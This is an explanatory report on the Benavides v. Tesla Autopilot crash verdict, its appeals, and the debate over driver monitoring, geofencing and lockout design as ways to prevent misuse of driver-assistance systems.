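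The monitoring system had repeatedly detected the driver's inattention. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switched Autopilot off after he ignored its warnings. He could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive, and he often pulled over to do so. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. A more accurate sensor would have changed little if he could still cancel the penalty in seconds. One of the plaintiffs' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that claim speculative.

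A Miami jury decided the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in August 2025. It found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67 percent responsible, according to the CarComplaints report *Benavides v. Tesla*. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the award against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. It adds that Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

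Tesla had won an earlier trial, in 2023, over a fatal crash. The company said the driver had been drinking and that nothing showed he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023). The Key Largo victims were bystanders who had never accepted Tesla's terms or seen its warnings.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. In November 2026 Tesla was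 still urging the court to vacate the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

### Whether the driver or the maker should prevent misuse

U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, makes a strong case for Tesla. A driver who accelerates through a stop sign while feeling for his phone is doing something obviously dangerous in any car, and nobody needs a warning about it. Tesla warned him anyway. The plaintiffs wanted three further safeguards:

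- software that would keep Autopilot off on unsuitable roads (geofencing)
- a camera to monitor the driver
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

The brief says that none of these was standard in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false stops. It also argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering driver assistance at all, because the plaintiffs did not claim that cars without it needed these safeguards.

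The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, and that other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. They also conceded that keeping Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

The argument about obvious danger is weaker than it looks, because drivers who know that looking away from the road is dangerous may not know that a car can detect a parked vehicle, keep steering towards it and neither brake nor sound an alert. Tesla says its manual covered this situation. The manual was on the car's touchscreen, and Judge Bloom let the jury consider whether the warnings were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports.

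Camera monitoring was also more established than the brief suggests. General Motors' Super Cruise was already using a camera to follow drivers' gaze when Teoh carried out his survey in 2018. Such a system was therefore feasible in 2019, but it might not have saved anyone in Key Largo. If it had waited five seconds before sounding an alert, as Ford's later did, McGee's car would have travelled almost 140 metres before the alert.

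The evidence suggests that a substantial minority of drivers will fail to respond to a hazard even when they have received instructions and are looking at the road. Critics of the makers go further, arguing that people cannot supervise a machine that rarely fails, so its design has to prevent misuse. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, attributed the crash to McGee's complacency and his confusion about what Autopilot could do. "Cannot" is too strong, because most drivers on the Swedish test track avoided the obstacle, and the drivers in the MIT study responded in time to every tricky situation the researchers identified. A carmaker that sells a million cars can still expect many failures, even though it can't predict which drivers will fail.

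The narrower claim is enough to justify some design limits, and the case for geofencing is the strongest because it does not depend on the driver's attention or beliefs. The fatal Autopilot crashes in Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo all happened on roads with junctions, where Tesla's manual said not to use automated steering. Geofencing would have kept automated steering off on all three roads. It would probably not have prevented every crash, given the experts' concession about McGee, and it would not have helped in Mountain View or in the two BlueCruise crashes, which happened on motorways.

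Geofencing a system to motorways would also protect it from altered stop signs, since motorways have none. This protection isn't available to systems meant for city streets, such as Full Self-Driving.

Liability could push makers towards such designs. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that damages encourage innovation by rewarding safer products. The Chamber of Commerce predicts that makers will abandon useful features instead. Both effects are plausible, but neither side can point to a measured change in what carmakers sell or how people drive. The cost of a verdict also depends on who gets hurt, so it is only a rough guide to which design to change.

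The jury's division of responsibility makes sense if the driver and the maker had different chances to prevent the crash. According to the order, McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds. But Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts over the previous three months, and could have made the next lockout last longer than it took him to put the car in park.
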